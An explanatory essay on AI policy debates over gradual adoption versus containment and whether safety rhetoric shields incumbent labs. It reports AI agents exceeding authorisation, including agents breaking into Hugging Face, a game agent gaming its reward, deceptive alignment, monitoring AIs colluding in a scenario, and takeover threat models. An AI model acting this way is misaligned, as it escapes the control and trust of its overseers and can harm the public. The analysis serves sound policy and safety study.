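# Normalising AI as a Route to Safety, and the Charge That Safety Talk Protects Incumbent Firms

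## What the dispute is about

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people debating AI policy have tended to conflate two questions. The first is whether advanced AI becomes safer when people and institutions adopt it gradually, find its faults through use, and govern it much as they governed electricity or the car. The second is whether warnings about dangerous future systems benefit the companies that issue them, by justifying rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. "Advanced AI" in these arguments means systems that do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, often as agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

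OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared that a future AI might escape human control. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that, as chatbots and image generators improved, the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, decided that the best way to a safe future was to get the technology into many hands, so that people could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. This practice is usually called iterative deployment. A developer releases successively stronger systems, and the developer and society learn from each before the next one arrives. The obvious worry is that some mistakes may be too severe to recover from.

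The charge that safety talk protects incumbent firms is an economic one. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve an industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. On this view, safety framing, which presents AI policy mainly as the prevention of severe harm from advanced systems, benefits established firms commercially, whatever its other effects.

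### Developers, models and kinds of harm

A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable AI models of its time, and in 2026 the term usually refers to firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms mostly sell access to their best models, which they keep on computers they control. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that once developers publish the weights, they can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters see this as the strength of open weights, because no single company controls who uses the model or how.

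The dispute also covers different kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that a user intends, as when a criminal has a model write phishing emails. An accident happens when a system doesn't work as its makers intended. For example, a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Misalignment happens when a system does what its design or instructions specify, but that isn't what the developer or user wanted. For example, an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

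All of these examples come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Many of the people calling for restrictions on AI regard it as the main risk, and this difference explains much of the disagreement about adoption. Hospitals can discover that a sepsis tool is bad and stop using it. It is much less clear whether anyone could do the same with a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal and perhaps hides the fact.

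### Three senses of normalisation

Normalising a technology can mean getting the public to accept it. Nuclear power lacked this acceptance in many countries. An accident can harm people who live near a plant, and the public backlash is commonly thought to have severely limited what the technology could achieve.

Normalisation can also mean the spread of use, which economists and historians call diffusion. About 20% of American adults had taken up the personal computer within three years of the first mass-market product. For generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, the figure was 40% within two years. But most of those people used it rarely, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024. How far it appears to have spread therefore depends on whether one counts users or hours.

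A technology can also become normal in a legal sense, when ordinary law covers it. In the United States, few people who sign a lease online wonder whether the signature counts, because the ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) similarly favours applying existing laws to AI's uses within particular sectors as the default. He also considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, which presumably makes that default easier to hold.

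A technology can be normal in one of these senses and not in another. Social media spread widely while regulators were slow to act, and many of its users blame it for social ills. Someone who wants ordinary law to govern AI may still want it to keep spreading slowly in hospitals, where medical regulators already require evidence. OpenAI's early argument combined acceptance with spread, but the two affect safety differently. Wide use makes the technology safer if it exposes flaws and somebody fixes them. Merely getting used to the technology doesn't change it, and may make people less careful.

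### Why the two questions are separate

Whether gradual adoption protects people depends on how AI systems fail and how quickly institutions learn. That is a separate question from whether safety framing serves incumbents, which depends on markets and on how lawmakers write rules. A company can gain from worry about a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do when people worry about house fires.

Even if frontier developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to keep rivals out, hospitals, banks and power companies might not notice a dangerous system in time. That would depend on how soon the failures show, how bad the first serious one is and whether anyone can undo it. The developers could also be right about the dangers and still profit from warning about them, because a justified safety rule may cost a large firm almost nothing but be more than a startup can afford.

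Some people in the debate hold these mixed positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm from AI more acute, but he adds that Anthropic is currently winning that race and objects to letting the industry police itself. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, calls many of the firms' safety views "very genuinely held". He thinks commercial considerations also matter a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic have spent huge sums on models and now face cheaper competitors.

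People's motives for proposing a rule are a separate question from whether it would entrench their employer or benefit the public. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concludes that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it", in answer to the accusation that their safety talk is merely a commercial tactic. Sincere leaders can still be wrong about AI, and their sincerity is little evidence of who would gain from the laws they want.

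A judgement about motive properly affects a judgement about danger in one case, which is when the evidence comes from an interested party. Much of what outsiders know about the strongest systems comes from the firms that built them. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The public can't inspect those models, so it makes sense to discount the claim somewhat, as with any interested witness. The discount weakens the testimony but is not evidence that the models are safe.

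Independent investigation helps, but people also dispute how independent it is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is the most prominent person to charge that safety talk protects incumbent firms. He replies that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic, the policy writer Aditya Sinha reports in The New Indian Express.

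### Spreading powerful AI or containing it

Lawmakers can't easily separate the two questions, because a single policy can bear on both. Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. They include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it without relying on the capability staying scarce.

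The case for nonproliferation is strongest if the danger is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that escapes human control, because governments can monitor a handful of developers but not thousands. If the danger is instead what people do to one another with AI, nonproliferation can make things worse, because it leaves fewer competitors and gives those that remain more power. It also creates single points of failure, since a flaw in a widely used model becomes a flaw in every application that relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines ran the same software.

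Wide access lets more firms compete and more researchers study the models, and it gives people who defend computer networks the same tools as people who attack them. But if a widely available model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, saying that fostering open-source AI would help to govern AI as a normal technology but would risk unleashing a superintelligence beyond control. They doubt that compromise can remove this tension. They still recommend wider access, but cautiously and with readiness to change course.

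The conflict is mainly over measures that decide who may build, hold or release a powerful model. Other measures would help on either view of AI, such as requiring reports of harmful events, protecting whistleblowers and bringing more technical expertise into government. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that both camps can agree on these.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares the positions that industry leaders had taken on those measures by the summer of 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for broad access, out of concern that a few gatekeepers would otherwise control the technology. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop open-weight models, though not a blanket ban on such models. Altman tried to support both sides. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one "where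 power is broadly distributed", yet Altman has also talked with the White House about tools for slowing development. Self-interest doesn't neatly separate the honest from the dishonest here, since Nvidia sells chips and benefits when more organisations run their own models.

Containment can concentrate power in governments as well as in firms. In June 2026 American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, Fable and Mythos, after Amazon raised concerns about a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes a choice between trusting firms with huge commercial incentives and accepting that governments may make high-stakes decisions in secret.

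Critics who say safety rules protect incumbent firms point to the cost of compliance. Much of the cost of testing, auditing and certification is the same whatever the size of the firm, so it is harder for small firms to bear. Lawmakers often respond by applying a law's duties only above a threshold of computing power or revenue. A high threshold exempts small firms, along with any dangerous models they make.

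### From 2023 to December 2026

- In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models. OpenAI's leaders also asked regulators not to apply similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* records.
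- In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- In April 2025 *AI as Normal Technology* appeared.
- In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.
- In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed loss-of-control incidents, events in which AI agents act outside what their operators authorised; OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On 28 July, by the count in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development.
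- On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed one, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

The latest round of the dispute began on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators working inside the labs. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. He also wants the government to have the power to halt development. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while praising competition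 as a guard against concentrated power.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had held what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the biggest initial public offering in history. Amodei said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also backed three bills to tighten export restrictions on American technology such as AI chips. A firm that only wanted an advantage would have little reason to delay its own model, but it might well want the export restrictions, because many of its cheaper open-weight competitors are Chinese.

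Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't suit the many small custom models that businesses now use. Against this, VandeHei and Allen noted safety advocates' longstanding worry that small models are dangerous too, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. They counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, but large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections had made legislation more likely. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the labs. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan had released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI law and add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that trains its own successors.

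## The case that gradual adoption makes advanced AI safer

The best-known version of this argument comes from OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI proposed to release weaker systems first, so that nobody would have only one chance to get things right.

People would use a weak system while the stakes were still fairly low and find out what it did badly, and the developer would fix what it could. Lawmakers would see the technology at work before writing rules for it, and firms and workers would begin to adjust. OpenAI preferred this to planning everything in advance because most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong.

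The argument assumes that AI improves through a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made this assumption explicit in 2025. If it is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, with systems jumping from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, people could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and developers should treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI says this is why it first withheld its language model GPT-2.

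Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the company was already practising iterative deployment in 2019, when it released GPT-2 gradually, starting with a smaller version. If he is right, caution and learning from use are easier to combine than OpenAI suggests, because a developer can widen access to a single model in stages and learn from each stage.

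OpenAI accepts that releasing a model can be unsafe. In 2023 it said that the risks of release, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, could come to outweigh the benefits, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It also thought that developers might need to slow down together at critical points. In 2025 it said that if a model's risks were unacceptable, a developer could instead test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI sets the criteria for these decisions in its own Preparedness Framework, so the public has to trust the company to notice when the risks outweigh the benefits.

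Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gives users a larger role. Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* (2025) defines its title as what happens when millions of people get access to a breakthrough technology at the same time. Each person gains from their own new abilities and from everyone else's, as a patient gains when the doctor has better tools. Hoffman wants individual users at the centre of AI's development, and expects this to keep AI in line with human values. In an interview, *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he supports "intelligent regulation" but argues for an iterative process that gets AI tools into everyone's hands.

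Kirkus Reviews' *Superagency* is less charitable, and says the book promotes industry-friendly ideas such as permissionless innovation, the freedom to launch a product without asking anyone first. Hoffman was also an early investor in OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*), so his optimism deserves the same scepticism as an interested party's warnings.

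All of this depends on people having time to react. A feedback loop between users and developers is little help if AI transforms the world in a few months. The most developed argument that there will be time comes from two academics who disagree with OpenAI about where AI is heading.

### Why AI's effects may come slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that gradual adoption makes advanced AI safer. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but only over decades, because a technical advance has to pass through four stages before it changes much.

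Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion follows as more of them do so. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, give examples and limits for each stage, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
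|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable method may still be too unreliable for a product |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and they worry about safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

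The argument depends much more on the limits on product development and adoption than on the limit on invention. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, people would still have to build products and reorganise their work around them.

Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on innovation. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone, so each round had to be small. In many other fields, much of what an AI product would need to learn has never been written down, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every sector, and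 sometimes in every organisation.

Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits, even when a company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of them overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

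The essay's account of diffusion relies on the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in the 1880s, but for nearly 40 years afterwards the spread of electric generators had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power found that it didn't make them much more efficient. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around a production line. That required new buildings and new ways of organising work, which firms could discover only by experimenting, industry by industry. Workers also got more autonomy, so employers had to hire and train them differently.

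If AI follows this pattern, regulators, insurers and employers will have many years to notice problems. But the 40 years in David's study are how long the benefits took to arrive. Harm can come sooner, because a criminal can use a new tool without first redesigning a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they explain that slow diffusion supports their view of jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. In their guide, they likewise say that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument.

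### Earning trust in minor tasks

The safety argument starts from the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. A model that isn't connected to anything can't treat or harm a patient. Before a new capability affects the world, people make a long series of decisions about what to build, what to connect it to and what to let it do, and they can intervene at each one. For the claim to be plausible, "deployment" has to include a developer's internal use. A firm that lets AI agents run its own computers has deployed them, even if it has no customers for them yet.

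Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make such a system's goals match human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop that growth from turning into power.

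Narayanan and Kapoor propose methods mostly familiar from computer security and engineering. One is "least privilege", which gives each system only the access that its task requires. Designers can also build in circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, make its actions reversible, and use simpler, more reliable programs to monitor the capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. In their guide they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They think such control would still work on AI that improves its own design, because permissions, laws and the need to experiment in the real world would limit the system from outside.

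Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust gradually, and they use this to answer a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the order so literally that it seizes the world's resources, including those people need to survive. They reply that a system gets important responsibilities only after behaving properly in a series of less important jobs, and that one this literal would fail at those first. For example, if someone sent a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

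There is some evidence that organisations behave this way. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern ones such as the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Safety was a major reason, since it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave outside the laboratory.

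Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, illustrates the difficulty. The model considered, among other things, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This made its predictions look excellent on old records, but in a live hospital the prescription comes after the diagnosis that the tool is supposed to help with. Using the tool revealed an error that the company's testing had missed, as advocates of gradual adoption would expect, but patients were exposed to the error in the meantime.

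Markets can reward caution too. Waymo was reportedly the most conservative of the self-driving companies, and it became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, and that regulators' power to revoke licences played some part.

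Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where they think neither markets nor regulators did enough. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media, so the case for learning through use is much better for the uses that resemble cars.

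A system might also behave well in minor tasks because it is waiting for major ones. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and they have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deceptive alignment an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and keep further defences outside the system in case detection fails. Critics of gradual adoption doubt that good behaviour in small tasks is much evidence about a system clever enough to fake it.

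### Defences downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor say the same defences outside the system have to be the primary ones against deliberate misuse. These defences are downstream of the model, at the places where an attack would do its damage.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive message to steal passwords or other information. An attacker who uses AI to target employees of a large company might search social media for personal details, choose people who have revealed a lot about themselves, write each of them a personalised email, and then exploit the accounts of those who fall for it. Few of these requests need to look criminal on their own. A marketer and a thief can ask for a persuasive email in the same words, and the model's developer can't see the thief's plan, which is in the thief's own software. Making the model refuse all such requests would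 deprive honest users of a useful tool, and a competent thief could get around a ban on only the blatant ones by rewording the request.

An email provider is in a better position because its filters can check incoming mail, which the writing tool's developer never sees, for suspicious patterns. If a message gets through, the victim's browser can block the malicious website, and the operating system can prevent unauthorised access. Training helps people recognise attacks that these defences miss. These protections work against a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it, and engineers have spent decades improving them against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want developers to stop training models to refuse harmful requests, which they say makes casual attacks somewhat harder, but they don't think anyone should rely on it.

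They make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Those measures would also help against terrorists who never use AI.

Defenders can use AI too. Google has added language models to its fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a 2026 essay that automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that schools,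 hospitals and power grids are under-defended now, and that better tools won't protect them unless somebody pays for the work.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies that would build resilience into four categories:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and equitable labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, by funding research on risks, requiring transparency from developers and hiring more technical experts into government
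- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI
- promoting competition, including through open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one

They call the first three categories "no regret" policies because these would be worth having even if their view of AI is wrong. Some of this language has reached the industry. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* defines AI resilience in much the same way and compares it with the seatbelts that societies added to cars.

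The fourth category includes the wider access that Narayanan and Kapoor concede might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their willingness to take this risk depends on how unlikely they think an uncontrollable superintelligence is. In their guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

They object to nonproliferation partly because they think it wouldn't work. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A government or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model, and others will be able to later as hardware and methods improve. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. Inspectors might be able to watch a few giant data centres, but they can't watch everyone who owns a decent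 computer, so the restrictions would have to become more intrusive every year to stay as effective.

The 2026 essay compares this with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, since publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

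Advocates of gradual adoption also think that nonproliferation would make a failure worse. If a society's safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, a single theft or a discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the policy. The society would then face the new capability suddenly and unprepared. Much safety research requires deep access to leading models, and only those companies' own researchers would have had it.

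Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's risks strange enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They say that an intervention becomes more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, but they object to keeping AI scarce as the main defence.

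They acknowledge the biggest practical weakness in their proposal themselves. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many others to act, and the American federal government has been bad at coordinating this kind of work. A restriction on AI companies, by contrast, may need only an order from the president. A fair comparison would judge resilience and nonproliferation as real governments would carry them out, and by that standard resilience looks weaker than it does on paper.

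### Adaptation for people who expect severe harm

One can favour adaptation without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) discuss loss of control as a possible existential catastrophe. They distinguish policies that change which AI capabilities exist and who can get them from policies that reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They call the second kind adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where preparing for a warmer world is a separate task from cutting emissions.

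Supporters of adaptation want more of it because they expect limits on capabilities to become less effective. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. Safeguards also fail, since some developers leave them out and users can often remove them cheaply. Safeguards that work can block good uses too. For example, a model without information about virology is less useful both to a terrorist and to a scientist trying to cure a disease.

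Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its harmful effects into five steps: development, spread, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation can interrupt the last three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. Suppose a criminal uses AI to send targeted phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff, warning them about suspicious messages, and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false designs on its servers, so that a thief who gets in can't be sure which are real.

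They apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make better ones. Regulators could forbid this in high-stakes roles until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. If that failed, people could audit the system's decisions before acting on them, and a government agency could have the power to remove a harmful AI from its role.

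A society would have to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that this can be slow. It took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, and some damage from AI could be irreversible. They therefore present adaptation as a complement to limits on capabilities and recommend that companies release their leading systems in stages to give everyone else more time.

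The policy researcher Helen Toner calls that extra time an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she distinguishes between the most advanced model at any moment and a fixed level of capability. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, so only a few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of them. Once someone has reached a particular level, though, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years.

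Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks preventing terrorists from ever getting a dangerous AI capability would become similarly invasive and hopeless.

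Governments do get a period in which they can foresee what attackers will soon be able to do but can't do yet, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. They could use it to help power companies and hospitals overhaul their security, build new defensive software with the best available models, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. They could also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or delaying their spread. Toner therefore supports limited restrictions, such as keeping the most advanced models private for some months or years, to allow time for the defensive work.

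How well this would protect people depends on whether the work can be finished before the buffer runs out. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that public models trail the best ones by only a few months, the buffer may be very short for an attacker who can rent powerful computers, even if it is longer for one with a laptop. Few hospitals could replace their computer systems in that time. Toner accepts that the necessary changes might take too long, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

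Toner also limits her argument to misuse. New technologies have long given bad actors more powerful tools, and people have usually adapted. But people have no experience of machines smarter and more capable than they are, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

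## The case that adoption alone will not make it safe

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, expect nearly the opposite of what they do. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI that takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply to Narayanan and Kapoor point by point. They think AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and will then be so capable that most arguments about its limits will be irrelevant.

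Anyone who accepts that forecast will probably find gradual adoption inadequate as a safety plan. But several objections to relying on adoption depend only on a weak version of the forecast, or don't depend on it at all.

### Harm before the public adopts anything

Users can't find a model's faults before its release, but the model could already do damage while the developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own, not a customer's.

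The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters who matter most are the AI labs, the government and the military. The labs face little regulation, they are very good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using their newest model at once. A lab could use AI to speed up its research, use the resulting better AI to speed it up further, and end up with a system far beyond anything the public has tried. Slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave the military out of their analysis, but in 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies.

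The best reply is to treat a lab like any other adopter and give its agents only the access each task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the research loop would accelerate out of control. AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and the two expect automation to keep increasing gradually. More research doesn't guarantee faster progress either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of over a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

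Alexander and his colleagues agree that the increase will be gradual, in the sense that their model contains no sudden jumps, but they expect the curve to become extremely steep. Even if they are wrong about the speed, the reply concedes that public adoption comes too late to protect people from a lab's internal agents. That protection depends on the lab's own controls and whoever checks them.

### Good behaviour when little is at stake

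Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give an AI system important work only after it has done minor work well. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will insist on this. In July 2025, after an update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer had instructed it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking whether it would take this too literally. X took Grok down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

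A harder problem is that a deceptively aligned system would pass the minor tests too. High-stakes situations are also rare and unlike everyday ones, so even a system with no hidden intentions might handle them badly. A developer can stage emergencies to see how a system behaves, but this works only if the system can't tell they are staged.

Alexander and his colleagues illustrate the problem of hidden intentions with espionage. An email provider can assume that its own spam filter isn't plotting against it. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its employees, so it works hard to find out whose side they are on, even if its computer security is good. Alexander and his colleagues think a very capable AI should get the same scrutiny as the agency's employees.

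Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the controls they propose outside the AI system are meant to work whether the AI is honest or biding its time. The AI Futures Project accepts this for the period when AI is close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better.

The worry is that the AIs that monitor other AIs may later be misaligned themselves. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on AI to defend against the other, and the two AIs make a deal instead. The main dispute is therefore over how long outside controls will keep working as AI improves, and a good record in minor tasks is little evidence about that.

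### A first failure that nobody can undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers usually learn to build things safely by first building some that fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not work for an AI much more capable than people, because if its goals were wrong it would kill everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those can't take over the world, so the first real test of the developers' methods would come with the first system that can.

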